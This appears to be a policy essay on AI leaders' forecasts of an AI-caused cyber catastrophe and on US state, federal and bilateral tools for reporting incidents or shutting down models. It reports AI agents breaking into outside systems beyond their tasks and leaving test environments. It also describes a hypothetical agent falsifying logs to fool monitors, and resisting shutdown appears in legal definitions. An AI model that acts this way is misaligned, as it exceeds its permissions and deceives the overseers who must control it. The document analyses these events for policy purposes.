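In July, Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* reported that its writers privately ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most. Almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop.

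Axios's report is the closest thing to a public ranking of the executives' worries, which The Economist did not provide in March. It differs from Futurism's account, which said the leaders worried most about a disaster that would make AI look toxic. However, Axios gave no names or numbers, so "almost all" could mean nine people out of ten or 45 out of 50. The leaders' greatest worry also may not be the disaster they consider most likely, because people asked for their greatest worry will consider how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. Axios called the pathogen a plausible scenario, not a likely one.

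Axios supported the executives' answer with the June letter and a new study in which 272 researchers estimated the risks of AI. It reported that they gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities, and another 12% chance of one from AI-enabled weapons. Both figures were above 20% without efforts to reduce the risks. The study has much less to do with pathogens or industry leaders than readers of Axios would think.

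### Where the 12% comes from

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This survey had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Of the 272 participants, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

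The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The 12% is the average they gave the catastrophic level in the second case. In the first case, the averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

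These two figures can't be added to get 24%, because the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the same abilities, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. They did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Their figures also don't show whether the pathogen or the cyberattack is more likely, since one category contains both.

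Axios also left out that environmental harm from AI got 12% as well, and that none of the 24 risks, including users' exposure to toxic content, got less than 5%. A 5% chance that toxic content causes a worldwide catastrophe seems high. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave the last one nearly empty, which would raise every estimate of an extreme outcome.

The selection of participants probably biased the results in the same direction. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form, so there is no response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities for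 extreme events than forecasters with good records do. The samples for individual risks were also smaller than the full sample. For example, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

Only nine participants worked for frontier AI companies, about 4% of those who named a type of employer, so the study is mainly an outside check on the industry's views. Its participants agreed with each other far less than the executives who answered Axios privately, who were nearly unanimous. When the researchers asked all the participants to pick the three risks that concerned them most, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose it.

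### A higher bar than Chernobyl

A Chernobyl moment could be much smaller than the catastrophes in the study. To count as catastrophic, an event must kill more than a million people, cause at least $100bn in damage, or do comparable harm to rights or democracy worldwide. Chernobyl's projected toll among the most exposed groups is about 4,000 deaths, 1/250 of the study's threshold. The response and decontamination cost $68bn, which is also below the threshold but excludes other losses. Chernobyl's death toll would place it one level lower, as "severe". Fukushima would qualify as catastrophic because of its cost.

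The cyberattack that executives describe probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe either. The researchers' scale rates a power cut across several cities, or a nationwide internet blackout, as severe, and reserves the top level, catastrophe, for events such as several countries losing power. A participant could, without contradiction, give a catastrophe a 12% chance and a severe event a 40% chance. The study's headline figure therefore doesn't show how likely a Chernobyl-sized disaster is, only that it should be more likely than a catastrophe.

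The periods also differ. At a constant annual risk, 12% over five years is about 2.5% a year, while some people in the industry expect their smaller disaster within one year.

### Planning for a public revolt

In early September, at a summit in North Carolina, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He was about to release one of them, and *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Axios, 2026) described the interview as a preview of the model's power and risks.

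On 9 October Axios published its most detailed account of what the companies expect, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if the public and politicians turned on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off access to financial services or the internet, or even power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents that escaped from a company's internal tests, or with a person who found an unexpected use for a model already available. Many industry insiders told Axios they believed a major event would happen within six to twelve months.

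The planners focused mostly on Congress. They assumed that the Democrats would make gains in the November elections and move fast to shut AI down, but would run into three difficulties. Many members of Congress are old and know little about AI. The economy depends heavily on building data centres and other AI infrastructure, so stopping construction could do serious damage. Open-weight models capable of harm are already in circulation. The companies also expected the Democrats to disagree among themselves, since their proposals range from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence.

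According to Curi, the executives imagine worst cases as part of the exercises, but mainly they are hurrying to educate members of Congress. They know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will seek after a disaster.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but said the company does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many organisations rehearse disasters they don't expect, as Curi acknowledges, and the Pentagon has run war games for decades, so the exercises are weak evidence of what the executives believe. Curi's statement that many top AI researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable is stronger evidence, but she bases it on unnamed sources.

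If Curi's sources are reliable, her October report provides some of the evidence missing in March. It comes close to confirming Futurism's claims that AI leaders thought a disaster was inevitable and feared it would taint the industry. It also describes executives preparing for harsh rules in the weeks after a disaster, though until then there had been little direct evidence that they feared such rules. But the report appeared seven months later, after a summer of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, so it can't establish what AI leaders thought in March.

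The March, July and October reports may also share sources. All three rely on private conversations with the leaders of a small number of companies, who know one another and read the same news. If they draw on the same few dozen people, they are much weaker evidence than three reports with different sources would be.

### Hinton's brownout

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast in an interview that The Guardian published on 3 November: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on an energy system rather than a nuclear accident. He had in mind an attack that "causes a massive brownout" and disables power grids or the world's financial system for an extended time. AI agents might do this on their own or on someone's orders.

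A brownout, a drop in voltage that dims lights and can damage equipment, is milder than the blackout in Landymore's headline. Hinton also said that "we could recover from it", and he thought it might make people pay attention, particularly world leaders other than Trump. Like Stuart Russell's unnamed executive, he was describing a warning shot, but unlike the executive, he didn't call it the best outcome available.

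He keeps this forecast separate from his larger fear. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), an article for Channel 4 News, he says there is a "significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity and argues that people are putting far too little effort into learning how to live alongside a superintelligent AI.

### Pathogen or cyberattack?

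The July and October reports seem to give different answers because Axios asked in July what worried AI leaders most, while its sources in October were describing what they thought would happen first.

An executive can consider a cyberattack more likely than a pandemic but worry more about the pandemic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the executive sees a 1% chance in the next year of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a million people, and a 50% chance of a cyberattack that kills a hundred. The cyberattack is 50 times as likely, but multiplying each chance by its death toll gives an average of 10,000 deaths for the pandemic and 50 for the cyberattack. By that measure, the pandemic is 200 times as great a worry.

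There are good reasons to expect a major cyberattack before an engineered pandemic. Axios points out that making a new pathogen today takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments. AI could supply much of the expertise, but someone would still have to intend to cause a plague, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work without attracting attention. Each of these steps gives the authorities a chance to intervene, and the June letter focuses on one of them, the purchase of DNA.

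A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and an attacker can try thousands of targets at almost no cost, fail at most of them and try again the next day. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to catastrophe: people turn AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. The second route is still theoretical for pathogens, but a cyberattack may not need a human attacker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems while only working to finish a task.

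A cyberattack is easier to recover from than a pandemic, which is one reason people fear a pathogen more. Engineers can disconnect a network, repair the flaw and restore the data from backups. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people, and Axios reports that health authorities might not recognise a new one until it was much harder to contain than covid.

The two fears also lead to different policies. AI companies can ask for DNA screening without changing their own products. Cyberattacks have no comparable checkpoint outside the industry, so a company that takes the October forecast seriously has to examine its own models, tests and the agents it runs internally.

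### The cyber catastrophes that did not come

People have predicted a cyber catastrophe many times before. Ciaran Martin, who teaches at Oxford and used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalled some of the predictions in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* in June 2025. In 2010 The Economist illustrated an article about cyber war with a city skyline under an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and the American defence secretary Leon Panetta later warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". The worst episode since then was in 2017, when a North Korean virus, WannaCry, and a Russian operation, NotPetya, did more than $10bn of damage within six weeks and disrupted critical services around the world. Most developed countries still tend not to attribute any deaths to cyberattacks in their official statistics.

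Martin gives three reasons for this. The first is that societies rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Trains are supposed to stop if the signals fail. Hospitals are the main exception, because a broken network can delay life-saving operations.

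His second reason is that only a few states have been able to carry out the most damaging attacks. Operations such as the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme in 2010 took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck. Governments with that ability also think about retaliation. American officials believe that China could do devastating damage to US infrastructure but is unlikely to try outside a serious confrontation.

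The third is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both sides scan networks for known weaknesses, and security companies that find a new flaw usually publish the fix for everyone. Although defenders have often lost, attackers have never had a lasting overall advantage.

Even in 2025, Martin considered the second reason the weakest. He expected AI to make attacks cheaper and easier, and worried about terrorist groups that have long wanted powerful cyber weapons and would be less careful than a government.

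Events in 2026 have weakened it much further. In the Mexican theft, one Claude user seems to have done what would normally take a team. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in April, but ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* reports that it later made an equally powerful model available to some customers. Martin also wrote that cyber operations "have no agency or moral compass of their own". OpenAI's agents had no moral compass either, but they chose their own route into Hugging Face, and no government had weighed the risk of retaliation first.

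The third reason has held up better. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to stop the agents, and software companies got early access to Mythos. This advantage depends on defenders using the tools. A large technology company can repair its software in a day, but many water companies and small banks cannot.

Nothing in 2026 directly contradicts the first reason. Planes, trains and power stations still have manual controls and people who know how to use them. But these safeguards protect lives much better than they protect services. The airline passengers of August 2023 were safe but stranded. The October forecast is about banking, the internet, power and water, and an attack on those could be "ruinous" in The Economist's sense without killing many people directly.

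Past failures are still a reason to doubt a forecast of disaster within a year. The rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the odds, puts the chance of a first event in the next year at 1 in n + 2 after n years without one. Sixteen years have passed since 2010, which gives 1 in 18, or about 6%. If the attacks of 2017 count as one such event, the same method gives 1 in 9. Someone who thinks a disaster in the next year is more likely than not has to believe that AI has raised the chance to about five to nine times these estimates. Some increase is reasonable to expect because powerful tools are spreading to careless people, but nobody has published evidence that it is that large.

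### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think the executives' warnings serve a commercial purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about how their products might one day destroy civilisation, so that politicians pay less attention to the harm those products do now, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

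Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from 2023. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which dealt mostly with existing harms. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warnings about extinction, and in the same speech she praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril infers the motive from this sequence. He doesn't claim to have a document like the records of the tobacco meeting, and he thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret.

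Kayser-Bril's charge fits some of the warnings better than others. It fits the June letter fairly well, since the letter asks Congress to regulate somebody else. It fits less well with the prediction that AI will cut off people's electricity or bank accounts within a year. That prediction concerns models that companies are selling now or are about to sell, so it is a poor way to distract politicians from present harm. The executives in Curi's report also expect the disaster to lead to the rules that Kayser-Bril accuses them of avoiding. Their lobbying could still support part of his case, since they hope to help write those rules.

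He also remarks that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, and so lost its credibility after Three Mile Island. An AI company that has warned of a disaster for years will not have that problem. It might also point to its warnings afterwards, which would give it a self-interested reason to issue a true warning.

The other version of the charge is that such warnings are meant to help sell shares. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligent AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*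 reports that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", a few weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan seems unlikely to have been marketing, since it would make a poor advertisement and he was responding to a colleague's resignation, whose timing he presumably did not choose. But a warning about a product's power can make investors want it more. In the September interview in which Altman called the next models sobering, he also asked people to take his word that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming. When Anthropic sold its shares in November, investors bought them eagerly despite the warnings. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that it felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before things got really bad. This suggests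 that fear can help sell shares, but it is not evidence that Anthropic spread fear for that purpose.

Axios answers the charge by pointing out that influential people have said the same for years. It cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, Musk's of up to 20%, and Amodei's of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Musk and Amodei run AI companies, so only Hinton's estimate really meets the objection.

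Saeri and colleagues provide a better answer. More than two-thirds of the participants who named a type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Participants answered anonymously and still gave high probabilities of catastrophe. They may be biased in other ways, since people who think AI is harmless seldom choose to study its risks, but they are not promoting shares in Anthropic. Martin, who doubts most predictions of cyber catastrophe, was also worried about new attackers using AI.

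The general worry has independent support, but particular estimates of the risk do not. Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from 99.99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that this is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". These estimates also concern extinction or the collapse of society, so someone could put that risk at zero and still expect AI to cause a major blackout next year.

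### When the forecasts can be checked

The forecast that Axios reported on 9 October 2026 was for an event in "six to 12 months", a period that ends on 9 October 2027. Taken literally, the forecast also means the event would happen no earlier than April 2027. No such event had happened by 5 December 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Last date | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, April 2026 | A "world-shaking" cyberattack | April 2027 | He called it only possible |
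| Industry insiders, October 2026 | A major event, most likely a cyberattack on basic services | 9 October 2027 | No minimum size, and an unknown number of forecasters |
| Hinton, November 2026 | A brownout that disables power grids or finance | End of 2027 | No minimum size or duration |
| Saeri and colleagues' participants | More than a million deaths, $100bn in damage, or comparable harm | September 2030 | A 12% forecast is compatible with either result |

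The October forecast is too loosely defined to judge. Curi's sources did not say how many people would have to lose a service, for how long, or how much of the attack AI would have to carry out. A bank's website failing for an afternoon could therefore count as fulfilling the forecast. A reasonable test would require a cyberattack that deprives most of a country, or several large cities, of banking, internet, power or water for at least a day. AI would also have to be a cause of the harm. The theft of customers' data from South Korean banks would not meet this test, because the banks kept working.

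Investigators may need time to find out whether AI was involved. The Chinese spying campaign and the Medicare break-in both took months to become public. If a large blackout happens in September 2027, it could be early 2028 before anyone knows whether the insiders were right.

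## What companies and governments could do after a disaster

If the cyberattack that industry insiders described to Axios happened in January 2027, the company whose model was responsible could switch it off at once, as long as the model ran on computers the company controlled. Officials would find it harder to shut the model down. By then, three American states will require AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of their laws lets a state order a model offline. Congress has passed no equivalent law. The federal government did force two models offline in June 2026, but only by using export controls in a way it had never tried before.

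### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

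New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. One with annual revenue above $500m counts as "large" and has extra duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In Illinois, the plan and a yearly independent audit become compulsory only in 2028.

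A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which in all three states means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

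A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1bn in damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

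| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
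| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | None | None |

Only large developers can be fined for failing to report. A $1m fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and is trivial for the biggest companies.

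New York and Illinois each have a rule that resembles a power to stop a model. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar rule. But the statement is mostly a list of company names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after a hearing, and neither act provides for cancelling a statement because a model has become dangerous.

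SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. An early draft of a later bill, SB 53, did not include this requirement, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

### Would the laws have covered the incidents of 2026?

Most of the year's incidents would probably have fallen outside the definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1bn in damage. Only the deception clause could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply gone unnoticed. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a military strike like the one in Minab would be hard to include even if AI had contributed to it.

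The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified under SB 53 either. After its security team recorded the break-in, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia, almost twice California's limit. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to an office in California, which has no duty to tell foreign governments.

The reports are also exempt from the states' public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. The rules should help the three states learn about an incident sooner, but customers and other companies may still have to wait for the developer, the victim or a journalist to tell them.

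### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreigners working in Anthropic's American offices. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

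*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that another American company prompted the export control order by telling senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

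The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later it relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

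The affair showed that Washington can get a model offline within hours if its developer cooperates. The legal basis for doing so is less secure. Export controls restrict what people send abroad or give to foreigners, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

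An export order is also poorly suited to a disaster within the United States. Once a developer could distinguish American users from foreign ones, it could obey the order and keep serving Americans. The order might not stop an agent that American staff were running inside the company, and both of OpenAI's break-ins began with agents it was using internally.

### The Lieu-Moran kill-switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that the June order shows the government needs a proper emergency power. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he wrote that officials had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown that people felt around the world. In July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create such options.

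The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100m worth of computing, offers it to others through an online service, and earns at least $500m a year from it. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

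After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act. A "covered incident" must already have happened; a forecast that a model might be dangerous would not be enough. The threshold is much lower than in the state laws. Ten deaths or $100m in economic damage would qualify if the developer or operator had not intended what the model did. A model's attempt to resist shutdown, hide its actions from monitoring, or pursue a goal nobody had given it would also qualify, even if no one got hurt.

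The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Disobeying it could cost up to $20m a day, and other violations up to $2m, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

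An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Both OpenAI break-ins were over before the company noticed them. The bill would require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, which wouldn't help with incidents they haven't noticed.

The bill might not cover the hack that Lieu uses to argue for it. It exempts what models do in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. A court might decide the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the text is unclear on this. The bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the hack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

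Switching off a widely used model could do damage too. Hospitals, banks and power companies may rely on it, and some may be using it to defend their networks against the attack that prompted the shutdown order. The bill tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but they would still have to judge that risk within hours in an emergency.

A government might also use the power to retaliate against a company. Judge Rita Lin found that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic by other means. Under the bill, an administration could shut down a company's main product for days before any judge reviewed the administration's reasons.

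Lieu compares the switch with the power to recall contaminated food or unsafe cars, and cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring such a switch. In early August he said the bill needed to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to introduce it again.

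### Anthropic's draft and the president's position

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only after showing a judge that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would protect companies from an arbitrary order much better than the kill-switch bill does, but officials would lose time gathering evidence, perhaps during an attack. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

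Some senators would rather act before a disaster. Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Elizabeth Warren has proposed a pause. Neither proposal has become law. Limits on what companies build next would not by themselves give anyone a way to stop a model already in use.

Without a new law, the federal response would depend heavily on President Trump, whose statements on AI have varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management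 but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

His administration's conduct suggests that it would issue another one-off order. In June it took two models off the market ten days after an executive order that set up only voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Just Security warned that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules, it might be left with only private directives like this one, which keep the public and other companies guessing about the threat.

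### The channel to Beijing

In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the promise governments made after Chernobyl to share warnings.

Such a channel would be most useful when nobody knows who is responsible for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that the agent had acted without orders and that its developer was stopping it. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and the developer may not have noticed the break-in yet. Beijing might also doubt the explanation, since a state that had ordered an attack would have a motive to blame a runaway agent.

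Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Neither leader announced a way for one country to make the other switch off a model.

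### Models that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a model like Claude because customers use it over the internet and the weights stay on servers the company controls or rents. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw because anyone who has downloaded it can run it offline and share copies.

After a disaster, a government could ask websites to remove the model's files and cloud companies to stop running it. That would slow the model's spread and inconvenience many ordinary users, but it would do little to stop an attacker who already had a copy.

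The kill-switch bill would address only part of this problem, because it is written for companies that operate a model and offer it as a service. It could cover a large American cloud company that ran an open-weight model for its customers, and that company could turn off its own copy. A developer that only published the files might fall outside the bill's definition, although the bill tells officials to consider how companies make weights available when they update that definition. Even if the law covered that developer, it could not completely carry out an order to shut down the model.

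The state reporting laws have a related gap because they require whoever trained a model to report, but not whoever used it. If a criminal downloads a Chinese model and uses it to commit a crime, the criminal has no duty to report the crime, and the developer may never hear about it. Even if the developer is required to report, an American state attorney general may have no practical way to enforce the law against it.

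For open-weight models, either developers have to take precautions before release or the people defending the targets have to take them. Developers can test a model before publishing it, and banks can repair the flaws it might exploit. The June order worked only because Anthropic still controlled its models.

### Why rivals may not agree to stop

After a disaster, several AI companies might want to suspend similar products until they understood what had gone wrong. A company that did so alone might lose customers to the others. If the companies agreed to stop together, they could face claims under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

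Companies already have reason to worry about being accused of illegal agreements. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar public statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement, because rivals can reach the same opinion separately. A private call in which they all promised to suspend their agents on the same day would be much stronger evidence.

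Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their position has some merit, because an exemption for "safety" could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices up or hold back a new competitor.

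Antitrust law does not stop a company from acting alone, so it does not excuse leaving a dangerous model running. It mainly slows a joint pause, because lawyers would want to approve each conversation between companies. A government order would remove most of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same order have not made an agreement with one another. But no official yet has clear power to give such an order to the whole industry.

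### A banking outage in January 2027

Suppose a Californian developer with more than $500m in revenue sells a frontier model nationwide and also uses it for its own research. At 8 a.m. on Wednesday 13 January 2027, one of the developer's internal agents, without being told to, breaks into a company that processes payments for banks in New York and Illinois. The agent disables several servers, and two million people can't use their cards or withdraw cash.

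At **8 a.m.**, the outage looks like an ordinary computer failure. The payment company can disconnect the affected servers and switch to backups without anyone's permission. Nobody knows yet that an AI agent is involved, so this is the only effective way to limit the damage.

At noon, the banks conclude that they have a serious security incident. Under a 2021 rule from federal bank regulators, each bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours, by midnight on Thursday. The payment company must tell the banks as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more. These duties come from banking law and would be the same if a human hacker were responsible.

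**At 3 p.m.,** engineers trace the traffic to the AI developer and call its security team, which finds the agent and shuts it down. If the developer refused, or couldn't tell which of its thousands of agents was responsible, no state official could use the new AI laws to order a shutdown. A state attorney general or one of the banks could ask a judge for an emergency injunction under other laws, but would have to explain what had happened while the engineers were still finding out.

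The Department of Homeland Security would have no kill-switch power unless Congress had passed the bill in December. The Commerce Department could send a letter like the one it sent in June, though it would be aimed at foreign users. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to invoke against Anthropic in February, but nobody has tested whether it lets the government switch off a model.

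**6 p.m.** The developer's lawyers consider whether the outage is a critical safety incident that they must report. Suppose it has cost shops and banks $300m. That is three times the kill-switch bill's threshold but far below the $1bn in the state laws. The losses may not count towards the $1bn anyway, because lost sales are not clearly damage to property, and customers who can't reach their money for a day still own it. The three AI laws might therefore not require anyone to report a large regional outage.

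Two discoveries could change that. The first is that the loss of control injured even one person, for example because a pharmacy's payment system failed and a patient went without medicine. The third part of the definition could then apply, though the developer might dispute the cause. If more people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The second would be evidence of deception. Suppose the lawyers learn at 6 p.m. that the agent had falsified its activity records to mislead the company's monitors, and they accept that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

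The developer has until 6 p.m. on Saturday 16 January to report to New York's new office and to the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois. It has until 28 January to report to California, where it is based. None of the three states' acts gives officials a right to enter the company and check that every copy of the agent has stopped.

Other developers may be running agents with the same weakness. Each developer can suspend its own agents, but no official clearly has the power to make them all do so, and a private agreement among them would risk a lawsuit. If the agent had passed through a server in China on its way to the payment company, the US government could use the incident channel to ask the Chinese government for help or to rule out a deliberate attack.

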